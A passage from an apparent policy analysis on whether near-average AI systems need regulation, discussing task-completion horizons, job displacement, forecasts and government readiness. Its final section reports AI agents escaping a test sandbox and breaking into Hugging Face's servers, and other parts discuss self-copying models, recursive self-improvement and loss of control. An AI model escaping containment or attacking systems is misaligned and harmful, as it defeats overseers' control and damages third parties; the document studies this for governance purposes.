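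Karnofsky went further and argued that a very large population of AI systems could overpower humanity. *Some thoughts on AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this assumes the copies can coordinate fluidly. The objection has weakened since OpenAI's agents coordinated an unauthorised break-in during a security test in 2026. But the case for rules about near-average systems doesn't depend on coordination, because a thousand people can each use an AI system to flood the same court even if the systems never communicate.

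A more damaging reply is that the copies are unreliable and their small errors compound. If a task has *n* steps, the system succeeds at each with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, then the system finishes with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. Aguirre does the same calculation with 97% per step and gets about one half. He remarks that people do such tasks all the time, so people must be more reliable than they seem. An employer who replaces ten clerks with ten thousand agents that fail at most long tasks would get many more attempts at those tasks, but most of the attempts would fail.

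The formula assumes that nobody notices a failed step. Suppose the system catches 80% of its failures and can retry each of those steps once. Its success rate rises from 95% to 98.8% per step, and from 36% to 79% over 20 steps. Modest improvements in self-checking can therefore greatly increase what a system can finish. Repetition also helps when one success is enough. Five independent attempts at the original 36% have an 89% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts may be expensive for an honest business, but a fraudster can usually ignore them, so compounding errors do less to prevent misuse than to prevent the replacement of employees.

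Human checking also limits what the copies can add. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, from computer design. If writing takes 80% of the time on a project and review takes 20%, adding agents to do the writing can make the project at most five times faster. The limit lasts only as long as the firm insists on review, and a firm whose competitors have stopped reviewing will be tempted to stop as well.

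### Many occupations at once

Earlier machines mostly took over particular jobs, so displaced workers could move to other occupations. A broad system could reduce demand for workers in those occupations too.

A simplified town with ten office occupations shows the difference. Each occupation has 1,000 jobs, and 50 people retire from each every year, leaving 50 vacancies. In the first case, a narrow bookkeeping program halves the number of bookkeepers that firms need. After the year's retirements, 450 bookkeepers lose their jobs, and the other nine occupations have 450 vacancies between them. Retraining would be unpleasant, but there is a job for everyone. If a broad system instead reduces the need for staff by just 10% in all ten occupations, retirements absorb half of the cut and 500 people lose their jobs. This is only slightly more than in the first case, but no occupation has a vacancy.

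People already use general systems for tasks outside their own occupations. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 43.5% of ChatGPT users' work messages about a specific occupation's tasks concerned an occupation other than the user's own. Marketing and engineering tasks spread most widely across occupations, and the pattern was stronger at small firms. This use could help displaced workers, since a former bookkeeper can take on some marketing with ChatGPT. But a shop owner can do the same, and may no longer need to hire anyone for it.

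Morris and colleagues give a reason to doubt that near-average systems would displace many workers. They associate economic disruption and job displacement with "Expert AGI", and they think OpenAI's definition of AGI fits the higher "Exceptional" level. A near-average system is well below both levels, and an employer who needs a specialist may not want software that does the job worse.

This is probably right about outright replacement but less convincing about the demand for labour, because employers consider price as well as quality. A firm might reject a mediocre translator at the usual wage but accept a mediocre translation at a hundredth of the price, especially for documents it would never have paid anyone to translate well. Morris and colleagues say that "Competent AGI" may bring rapid societal change. Where they place job loss is a judgement about likely effects, not a finding from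 employment data.

A study by OpenAI gives some support to the more cautious view. According to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), people in the most exposed jobs, such as data entry and bookkeeping, already use AI for three times as many of their relevant tasks as people in less exposed jobs. That is still only a fraction of what AI could theoretically do. The researchers think wider use might increase demand for some kinds of work. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the gap between possible and actual use is an obstacle to sudden displacement across many occupations. If the gap closes slowly, displacement may call for better unemployment insurance and retraining more than for rules about releasing models.

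### Expert peaks in an average profile

Like the hypothetical System C, a real system could have an unremarkable average score and still be expert at something that matters for safety.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models with a simulated network attack that takes 32 steps. In April 2026 a model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May the result was 6 of 10. If the steps are independent, those results require average success rates of about 96% and 98% per step. At 95% per step, a system would finish about one attempt in five. The median working-age adult would almost certainly never finish the attack.

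Ten attempts is a small sample, and chance alone could easily produce the difference between 3 and 6. The attack was also simulated, so the success rate on a real network could be quite different. Still, the result shows that a system can complete a long, specialised task, which people might have ruled out because of the argument from compounding errors. Someone who knew only that the model forgets appointments and struggles to organise a bathroom renovation would not have predicted this result.

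Morris and colleagues note that the order in which a system acquires its abilities may matter for safety, for example if it becomes very knowledgeable about chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning. They also expect the risks below the "Expert" level to come more from what people do with AI than from the systems' own aims. A system below that level overall but expert in one area would pose this kind of risk, because it would give a person of ordinary skill access to an ability that used to take years to learn.

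But if the danger comes from a system's strongest abilities, its average ability seems irrelevant. Critics of the phrase "human-level AI" argue that each serious risk depends on particular capabilities, and that a system can have those while failing at many things people find easy. It also doesn't have to acquire them the way humans do. The first chess programs to beat the best players probably had worse intuition about positions than their opponents, and won by searching through far more moves. On this view, a law about near-average systems would apply too late to a dangerous system with poor general abilities, and would burden a harmless one with good general abilities.

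This is a sound objection to using "near-average" as a legal threshold, because a legislature worried about network attacks should test for the ability to attack networks. But it does not show that near-average systems need no rules, since an if-then commitment about a specific ability is itself a rule.

Breadth still affects how much testing the developer has to do. Aguirre observes that the scope of a narrow system is predictable; a chess program, for example, will only ever play chess. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, but it acquired many abilities they had neither predicted nor intended. To find a general model's dangerous strengths, testers have to look in many areas, including some where nobody had reason to expect any.

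Testers also have to find out whether a peak is useful to someone who wants to do harm. A model may answer expert questions about biology correctly and still be of little help to a beginner in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2026. They assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with or without AI models from mid-2025. Four of those with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five of those without it (6.6%).

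The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn large numbers of novices into competent laboratory workers. But so few people in either group succeeded that a trial of this size would probably not have detected an effect even if AI had doubled a novice's chance of success. The trial also cannot show how much a model would help someone with training, who might need advice on only one difficult step.

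Most importantly, the trial cannot show what later models would do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on real tasks from Epoch's research, so the models in the trial were already more than a year behind. A later model might explain a procedure better or identify a beginner's mistake from a photograph. Equally, the difficulty might lie in manual skill rather than the instructions, in which case better models would change little. Only another trial could distinguish between these possibilities.

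### The same error in many places

Suppose 1,000 firms each employ a bookkeeper, and each bookkeeper has a 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule. About ten firms will file incorrect returns, and more than twenty are very unlikely to. Now suppose all the firms use one AI system, which also has a 1% chance of misreading the rule. The expected number of incorrect returns is still ten, but 99 times out of 100 there will be none, and one time in 100 there will be 1,000. A tax office can deal with ten mistakes much more easily than with a thousand in the same week.

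Shared errors also make checking less effective. If two bookkeepers each miss one mistake in ten, independently, both will miss only one mistake in a hundred. Two copies of a model with the same error rate may share blind spots, and so both miss nearly one in ten. A firm that asks a second copy to review the first copy's work could believe it has a safeguard when the review catches very little.

Near-average systems may be especially prone to this problem. People check a system that fails constantly, and they have less need to check one that is nearly always right. A system in between can be good enough that people stop checking it, yet still make many mistakes. Morris and colleagues list over-trust among the risks of using AI as a consultant, and they expect the risk of incorrect work to fall once systems reach the "Expert" level. *Four Phases of AGI*, an essay on how risks differ across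 levels of AI, raises the concern that people who come to depend on AI workers will be more vulnerable to accidents.

On the other hand, a shared error is easier to repair. If a thousand bookkeepers have each misunderstood something different, somebody has to find and correct each misunderstanding. When one model applies a rule wrongly, complaints will arrive from many firms at once, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers can fix it for all of them in a day. The copies also aren't perfectly uniform. Aguirre points out that a system's outputs contain some randomness, so it may not give the same answer twice, and different firms give their systems different instructions and records. Some of the thousand returns would therefore be correct.

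This reply works best for mistakes that somebody notices. A system that slightly undervalues benefit claims from people with irregular work histories might cause no obvious failure. Each office would see a few puzzling refusals, and the pattern would appear only if someone combined records from many offices. Open-weight models also can't be repaired centrally. So the case for rules here rests mainly on the need to report errors to someone who can compare them and to keep an independent check on important decisions.

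### A short stop before expert ability

Aguirre worries mainly about what comes after AI reaches the average human level. He accepts that AI systems competing with ordinary people, or even with experts, could be manageable, because the world already more or less manages many clever people with plans of their own. "But we won't get to stay at roughly human level," he writes.

He gives three reasons. Developers compete for profit, so each must keep improving its models. Users compete too, and those who refuse a better system will fall behind those who accept it. Most important, in his view, AI can help build better AI. Companies already use it to write training data and software tools, and each improvement makes the next one easier. He sees no reason for this process to stop at the human level, since current systems already exceed people in some respects, such as reading speed.

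Aguirre concludes that governments should act while systems are still manageable. Once a more capable system exists, the company that spent a fortune on it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal or leak it. After it has spread, withdrawing it would be extremely difficult. He therefore opposes building powerful systems first and deciding afterwards whether they are safe. He proposes legal limits on the computation used to train and run AI, and strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for harm caused by systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

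A limited but trustworthy personal assistant would be exempt from the strict liability because it lacks the third property. Aguirre's proposal therefore treats near-average systems fairly leniently. He wants to act when they appear because of what he expects to come next, so someone who rejects that forecast has little reason to accept the timing.

*Four Phases of AGI* compares the human level to visible light, a small part of the electromagnetic spectrum. In one timeline it considers possible, human-level systems last from 2025 to 2028, and then moderately superhuman ones replace them. Progress on individual tasks can be that fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of what the test could measure fifteen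 months later.

This reasoning has a gap, however, because the median working-age adult cannot do AI research, and a system that merely matched that person could not do it either. To speed up AI development and start the self-improvement that Aguirre fears, a system would need expert ability in AI research, which it could gain before or after its other abilities became average.

Evidence from early 2026 suggests that the peak was not yet high enough. Anthropic concluded that its model Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that conclusion and agreed, because evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations, indicated that the model could not do such work in key areas. But METR added that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Stronger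 models have appeared since, and the verdict on Opus 4.6 is of limited use for judging them. The weakness in the original evidence matters more to the case for rules, because it suggests that outsiders may struggle to tell from a company's own account whether the short stop is ending.

Progress might also slow down. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's first scenario is that the exponential trends flatten or shortages of energy and chips hold them back, although the company considers this unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. Even if systems do become expert quickly, the worst dangers may still be some way off. Morris and colleagues associate most existential concerns, meaning threats to humanity's survival, with the "Exceptional" and "Superhuman" levels. *Four Phases of AGI* notes that large companies and governments employ between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions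 of people, so a system that can outperform one person may be many orders of magnitude away from outperforming a society.

None of these arguments establishes how long the stop will be. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, records that experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, and that some saw AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software. It still concludes that the possibility justifies preparing now. That is reasonable if the preparation imposes little burden, as would be the case for a requirement that companies measure how much of their research is done by AI. A limit on computation would be much more burdensome, so it would need stronger evidence that the acceleration is coming.

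### Which mechanisms need breadth

Only the effect on many occupations depends entirely on breadth of ability. A narrow program can put bookkeepers out of work, but it cannot also reduce the number of other jobs they might take.

Almost any software can be copied cheaply in large numbers, so a program that only drafted legal claims could flood the courts as effectively as a general assistant. With a broad model, the same hardware can switch from drafting claims to faking invoices, which gives the authorities more places to watch. A narrow program can also repeat errors, as when a widely used credit-scoring program makes the same mistake about thousands of borrowers, but a broad model can carry one flaw into tax returns, benefit decisions and medical letters at once.

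Expert-level hacking ability is just as dangerous in a specialised tool as in a general model, but in a general model it is harder to find and becomes available to people who acquired the system for some other purpose. A system that was expert only at AI research could likewise begin the self-improvement that Aguirre describes, even if it were useless at office work. A law that applied only to broad systems would cover neither the hacking tool nor the research system. Regulating only specific dangerous abilities would cover both, but it would not help a bookkeeper who loses their job to a broad system and cannot find another.

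## How much warning there is and how long preparation takes

A legislature needs time to write rules and hire people who can apply them, whichever abilities it decides to regulate. Part of the argument's first premise is that near-average systems can arrive soon, and the third premise is that preparing for them takes longer than the warning time. Rules come too late when the delay in deciding (*d*) plus the lead time (*L*) exceeds the warning time (*W*).

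### How quickly AI can pass people on a test

Human test-takers averaged 60% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The best model scored 3.0% in May 2025, and a system reached 72.9% in February 2026. AI went from far below the human average to well above it in nine months.

A government that started preparing on the day of the 3.0% score and needed 18 months would have been ready in November 2026, at least nine months too late. But hardly anyone would have acted on a score of 3.0%, and a government that waited for 30% would have been ready even later. Any warning sign has this problem, because much of the warning time has passed by the time people believe it.

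A system that solves puzzles may still be bad at dealing with an angry customer, so a useful warning sign would have to cover more of the work people do.

### METR's time horizon

The measure that forecasters use most is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed with a given reliability. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, for a task that takes a person a time *t*,

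P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here *a* reflects the agent's ability, and *b* is how sharply its chances of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success, is 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is 2^((a − 1.39)/b), which is always shorter, sometimes much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%.

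A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, and an agent with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person could do in two hours. The people METR timed had about five years' experience on average but knew nothing about the particular project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Using them as the comparison is a version of the professional reading of "average". The median working-age adult could not do most of these tasks in any length of time.

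*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives approximate horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Researchers who study these figures agree that horizons have grown exponentially, but their estimates of the doubling time differ.

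| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's full series since 2019 | 3.6-fold |
| About 4 months | Several estimates from 2026 | 8-fold |
| 109 days | METR, since 2024, older set of tasks | 10-fold |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024, newer set of tasks | 17-fold |

The estimates of about four months come from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (4.2 months, for the 80% horizon) and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives 4 to 4.5 months. The figures of 196 and 89 days differ partly because they cover different periods, and progress has been faster since 2024. The choice of tasks also matters. When METR (2026) introduced its newer task set in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not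 changed.

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which an agent starts to fail half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent cannot do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or longer, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

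The human times are uncertain as well. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them could reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

Errors of this size affect the timing less than their size suggests. If the true horizon is shorter than the published one by some factor, and growth continues, AI reaches any given horizon later by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of that factor. With a doubling time of four months, a 30% reduction adds a delay of two months and a 60% reduction adds about five. Differences between kinds of work affect the timing much more. METR (2026) found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both grow at the same rate, computer use by sight would lag behind software by about two years with a four-month doubling time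 and by three years or more with a 196-day doubling time.

### Longer tests and real work in late 2026

METR has since tried to extend its measurements, and published an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update as evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for two of the update's findings, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

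These figures are second-hand, but they are close to the earlier trend. Growth from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in early September would be a doubling every four months, although METR measured the two models on different tasks.

The update also tested judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. Much ordinary office work has no automatic check either. The invented office system has to decide whether a customer's complaint deserves a refund, and nobody may ever find out whether it decided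 correctly.

Data from real work gives much shorter horizons than METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

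In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue that METR's chart misleads people about both the present and the future. He thinks real work at OpenAI and Google is far messier than the tests, and that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

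A rough calculation supports part of this. If OpenAI's two groups of tasks represent three-hour and six-hour tasks, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The October figure is far below a working week, but the increase since March implies a doubling every five months, which is not much slower than the trend on METR's tests. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 17 minutes, which agrees with Naam. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI's staff may also have given their agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

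How fast AI has improved depends on how reliable an employer needs it to be. Systems have improved rapidly for an employer who can check the results and discard half of them, but much less for one who needs invoices to be right four times in five.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly because researchers used it as an assistant. Employees with access to the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls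 and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken.

The finding matters for warning time because it depends on models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the rate had not changed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) That conclusion does not hold once the internal models are included. A legislature that watches public releases therefore sees the change later than the company does and has that much less warning.

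Zvi says that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He thinks the result is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By his naive extrapolation, which assumes that nothing will slow the process, full self-improvement is less than a year away. METR reported no significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders cannot check it.

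### The case for longer timelines

Many informed people expect much slower progress, and if they are right, legislators can wait for better evidence. The best-known figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

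Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability for that is 80%. The implied chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, so the unconditional forecast is even later than the headline one.

Not all forecasts have moved closer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that in February 2025, the median date for the "first general AI system" on the forecasting site Metaculus was mid-2030. By July 2026 it was October 2032. The expected wait grew from a little over five years to more than six during 17 months of apparently rapid progress.

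The sceptics have good reasons to doubt the short forecasts. Most of these forecasts rely on tests, and Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tests provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR scores most tasks automatically, which favours tasks with one clear answer. Its agents do not have to cooperate or compete with anyone, they rarely have to use a limited resource sparingly, and few of their tasks have severe consequences for a mistake. Witkin adds that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR acknowledges that the tasks are unrealistic, and reports on its time horizons page that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

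The recent speed of progress may also be temporary. Companies have rapidly increased the share of their computing power that they spend on reinforcement learning, and that share cannot keep growing for long. Once it levels off, progress could return to the slower pace of 2019 to 2024. Some researchers doubt that any amount of computing power would be enough to reach human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system to get there.

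These reasons apply most strongly to forecasts of expert ability across every kind of work, and less to forecasts of near-average systems. The Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could miss that standard even if it outperformed ordinary professionals in every occupation, or if it excelled at everything except running a school. Another Metaculus question, about "weakly general AI", requires one system to pass a limited conversation test, do well on a school mathematics exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and learn an old video game. That is much closer to average ability, and in July 2026 the median forecast for it was August 2028.

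*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text was mostly drafted by language models under human direction, uses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers to show how much definitions matter. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to put the machines to work, was 2116. Differences in wording alone could move answers by 10 to 15 years. The report finds that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data.

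The experts' record is also a reason not to rely on their median. The two dates in the 2023 survey were 13 and 48 years earlier than those in a survey one year before. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This doesn't show that AGI is close, because the experts could be underestimating benchmark results but be right about work, as we would expect if Naam's argument is correct.

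No one has found a way to settle in advance how much warning there will be. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, draws on OECD scenarios that range from a plateau to continued acceleration by 2030. The OECD thinks the evidence can't rule out any of them, and Xavier concludes that public institutions need rules that would work whether progress slowed, continued or sped up. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They suggest deciding in advance which observations should make a government abandon its longer timelines, such as AI autonomously completing software projects that last several weeks. If the reports about Astra are correct, AI could complete tasks of that length in METR's tests within months, but doing so reliably on real projects could take considerably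 longer.

### Readiness as something a government can test

Lead time is hard to estimate when "being prepared" could mean anything from a published strategy to a staffed office. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) defines readiness more precisely. A state is ready if it knows, well before a crisis, who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. Even without a forecast of when this will happen, one can ask today who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom that agency would have to consult, and whether it could legally order the company renting out the computers to switch them off.

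The same test applies to the hypothetical office system. When it sends money to the wrong account, someone must be able to receive the complaint, legally demand the developer's records, and understand them. A regulator that can only receive complaints is not ready, even if the law that created it has been in force for a year.

Mengesha and colleagues contrast their method with ranking risks by likelihood and preparing for the worst of them. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. The UK's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so it would exclude most of the forecasts above.

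Their alternative starts with a deliberately varied set of scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each group they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations. They then list what a government might have to do as pairs of an action and a target, such as "cut off" and "a deployed system". Raters judge whether each pair is needed in the scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. The raters also judge how well it would work and how much damage it would do to others.

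In the pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 such capabilities and judged that a government could not improvise 12 of the 13. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing agencies could do more. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government missing just one of those 12 might be no better off than one with none.

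Coordination between institutions was useful in most scenarios but could decide the outcome in only 4% of them, compared with 32% for cutting off a deployed system. Because coordination takes few resources, Mengesha and colleagues still recommend starting there, by naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. They cite a Chatham House study of the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry computer attack and COVID-19, where governments built such contacts only after each crisis had begun.

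The numbers are weak evidence, and Mengesha and colleagues say they consider them tentative. They made the ratings themselves, at most two people rated each capability, and four-fifths of the list remains unrated. They also assume a generic competent government rather than auditing a real one, so the pilot does not show how unprepared any country is. The pilot concerns national emergencies, whereas most harm from a near-average system would be smaller and more ordinary. The most useful parts are the method and the finding that capabilities can depend on each other.

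That dependence affects lead time. If a response needs *n* capacities and work on all of them can begin at once, the lead time is that of the slowest:

L = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

If each step has to wait for the one before, the lead time is the sum of the time each step takes. The hypothetical committee needs two years because the statute takes 12 months and the regulator then takes another 12 months to recruit and train staff. If the legislature let an existing agency start recruiting before the statute passed, both could be finished in 12 months.

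### Which preparations cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse, two philosophers who expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, support early preparation but think some of it can wait. They agree in some cases with people who think well-behaved superhuman AI could solve most other problems for us. There is little point in spending more today on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better, and preparing for nanotechnology can mostly wait as well.

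Preparation cannot wait for help from AI if the problem arrives before that help. AI that disrupts public debate might arrive before AI that helps govern the disruption, and people who used AI to seize power would then control whatever came later.

Some tasks also involve delays that better AI would not remove. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, officials serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the US regulator that approved the first COVID-19 vaccines. It had to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance, and a key meeting took place almost a month after the trial results appeared.

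Other opportunities close early. Countries are setting the norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may last. Agreements to share power are also easier to reach while nobody knows who will need them. Two rivals might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits of advanced AI to a 20% chance of all of them, but the winner has no reason to share once the race is over.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "AGI" for what Morris and colleagues call "Expert AGI", and much of their argument concerns still more capable systems. Near-average systems would not remake science in a decade, so their case for agreements between great powers does not apply to them. Their point about delays still applies, because a regulator needs as long to train an inspector for a near-average system as for a highly capable one. They also observe that civil servants in sensitive posts in the US and UK could not easily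 use the best publicly available AI models. This matters for near-average systems too, because an official who has never used such a system is badly placed to judge a report about one.

By this reasoning, a legislature could wait to write detailed standards for office software until it has evidence from use. It should first train staff, secure the power to demand information and decide who is in charge, because these steps take a long time and would be useful under almost any forecast.

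### Comparing warning with preparation

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the audits of AI developers that the law requires begin in 2028, about 18 months later. The full lead time is longer, because legislators first had to draft and pass the bill, and the first audits will take a while to produce results.

If the trends in METR's tests held for those 18 months, the length of task that AI could complete would grow about 7-fold if it doubled every 196 days, about 22-fold if it doubled every four months, and almost 70-fold if it doubled every 89 days. At the four-month rate, if AI could handle a one-day software task when the governor signed the law, its successors could handle tasks of about 22 working days by the time the audits began.

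The multiples show only how different the systems that auditors examine could be from the ones that legislators had in mind. They do not mean that AI would be 22 times as dangerous, because the danger of a system depends on the particular things it can do, who has access to it and how well potential victims can defend themselves, none of which METR's chart measures. A fraudulent message that takes a person ten minutes to write can do far more damage than a month spent tidying an old program. Task length is also a poor guide to ability outside the tests. METR estimated that a 2025 Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes, and noted an OpenAI test in which the price of a programming job did not predict whether a model could do it.

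If the invented committee began work on 1 January 2027 and had a lead time of 24 months, it would be ready at the start of 2029. The table compares lead time with the median forecasts from mid-2026.

| Forecast | Median arrival | Committee's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | About 4 months late |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | Nearly 4 years early |
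| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | About 18 years early |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | About 21 years early |

On the median forecast, the third premise is false by a wide margin for systems that outperform leading professionals in every office occupation. A legislature concerned only with such systems could reasonably wait several years. For systems closer to average ability, warning and lead time are about equal, so a small change in either determines whether the premise holds. If "near-average" means better than the median adult at most specialised tasks, such systems very probably exist already, so no warning time remains.

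A median forecast is also a poor deadline. The forecaster thinks arrival by that date is as likely as not, so a government that aims to be ready exactly then accepts an even chance of being late. How much earlier to aim depends on how much harm would come from being late and how much from making rules early, and people who accept the same forecast can disagree about that.

A government can also decide before any sign appears, which makes *d* negative. If the committee had commissioned its regulator 14 months before the first credible sign of the office system, there would have been no gap, because those 14 months and the ten months of warning would have covered the 24-month lead time. But it would have had to spend the money without knowing whether the system would ever arrive. That risk is small for a few trained inspectors and a power to demand test results, and the inspectors could do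 other work in the meantime. The risk is larger for a detailed code covering a product that nobody has seen.

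## Why acting only after deployment can be too late

The fourth premise of the argument is that even a government with trained inspectors and the power to demand test results would sometimes act too late if it waited, as it does with many other products, until an AI system was on sale and something went wrong. Harm can occur while a developer is still testing a system or using it privately. Nobody can withdraw published weights, and people may come to depend on a system so heavily that withdrawing it does serious damage. The threat of lawsuits may also fail to make developers careful if they could never pay for the damage, or if nobody could trace it to them.

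### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access, without some of the safeguards used in its commercial products, since those would have kept the tests from showing what the models could do. The agents got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

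According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few OpenAI employees used and that the company never intended to release. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with more safeguards.

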